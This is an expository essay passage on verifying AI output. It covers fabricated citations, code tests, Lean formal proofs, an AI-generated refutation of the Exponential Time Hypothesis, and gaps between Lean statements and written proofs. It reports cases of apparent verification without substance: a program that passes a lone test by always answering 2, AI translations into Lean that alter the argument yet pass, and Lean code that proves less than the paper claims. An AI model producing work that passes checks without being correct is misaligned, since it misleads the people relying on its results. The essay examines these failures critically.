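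Many authors evidently skip the check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one in 277 from early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers from 2024 and 2025 with at least one invented reference in computational linguistics, a field whose researchers know these systems well. Looking up the titles would have exposed many of these references, but it would not expose a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain, which was a common fault in the legal research tools.

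### Running the code

A program can be tested outside the model by running it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* cites work in which models fixed their code much better when the prompt included the results of running it. Models in the self-correction studies lacked a reliable sign that something was wrong. An error message provides one, and often a hint about where the problem is.

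Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a model writes a program to count the Ds in a word, and the only test is that LADDER should give 2. A program that answers 2 for every word passes, but it gives the same wrong answer for DEEPSEEK that DeepSeek-V3 gave. More tests would catch that program, but no finite set of tests covers every word, while a proof can.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

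A formal proof is a list of statements. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) attributes to the mathematician David Hilbert a definition in which each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, *A* and "*A* implies *B*", which together give *B*. Checking the list takes no insight, because a program can go through it line by line and stop if a line breaks the rule. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, uses a richer set of rules but checks proofs just as mechanically.

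In October 2026 this kind of check supported a result that few people expected. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns how long it takes to solve 3-SAT. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the time must grow exponentially whatever method is used, so that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Many other results about how hard problems are to solve assumed it was true.

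On 26 October OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it is false. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof gives a method that solves a puzzle with *n* variables and *m* clauses in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \times 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where *O* hides constant factors. The exponent is *n* multiplied by a fraction, log log *n* divided by the square root of log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶, one half when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and one sixteenth when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Whatever *c* the hypothesis proposes, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*.

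Nobody could have confirmed this by running the method. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with this speed tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Along with the written proof, OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic then released its own refutation, and two computer scientists posted simpler proofs.

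The systems that find such proofs are not reliable by themselves. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on major open problems, and according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), its AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. Three of the manuscripts have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. In the earlier example of 1,000 proofs, an exact checker would accept only the 100 valid ones. Frequent failures by the generator are therefore acceptable as long as someone is willing to pay for the attempts.

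For claims that logic can settle, Lean provides an external filter of the sort that Chomsky and his co-authors say language models lack. But a person or program must first translate the proof into Lean, which takes extra time. For OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

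### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily the two statements can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, which includes zero, and this makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

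Lean accepts that as well-formed but would reject any proof of it, so someone would notice the slip. A slip that makes the theorem trivial is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*, Lean would accept a one-line proof.

Xena found that, of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

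Comparing the statements takes a few minutes when they are short, but it can be a large job. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider compared the two statements and found that the Lean version correctly expresses the intended result. For Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude agents formalized, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

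A correct formal theorem doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI translating an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, even if the AI has changed the argument. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than any computational problem, though many theorems are easy to translate. A mathematician who wants to learn why a result holds still has to read the written proof critically. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data", which experts have yet to turn into understanding.

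Most questions people ask a chatbot have no test of this kind. A programmer could write "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July" as a formal statement, but could prove it only by adding his date of birth as an axiom. Lean would then certify whatever date the programmer entered. Finding the correct date would require a birth record or a reliable web page, which brings back all the difficulties of retrieval.
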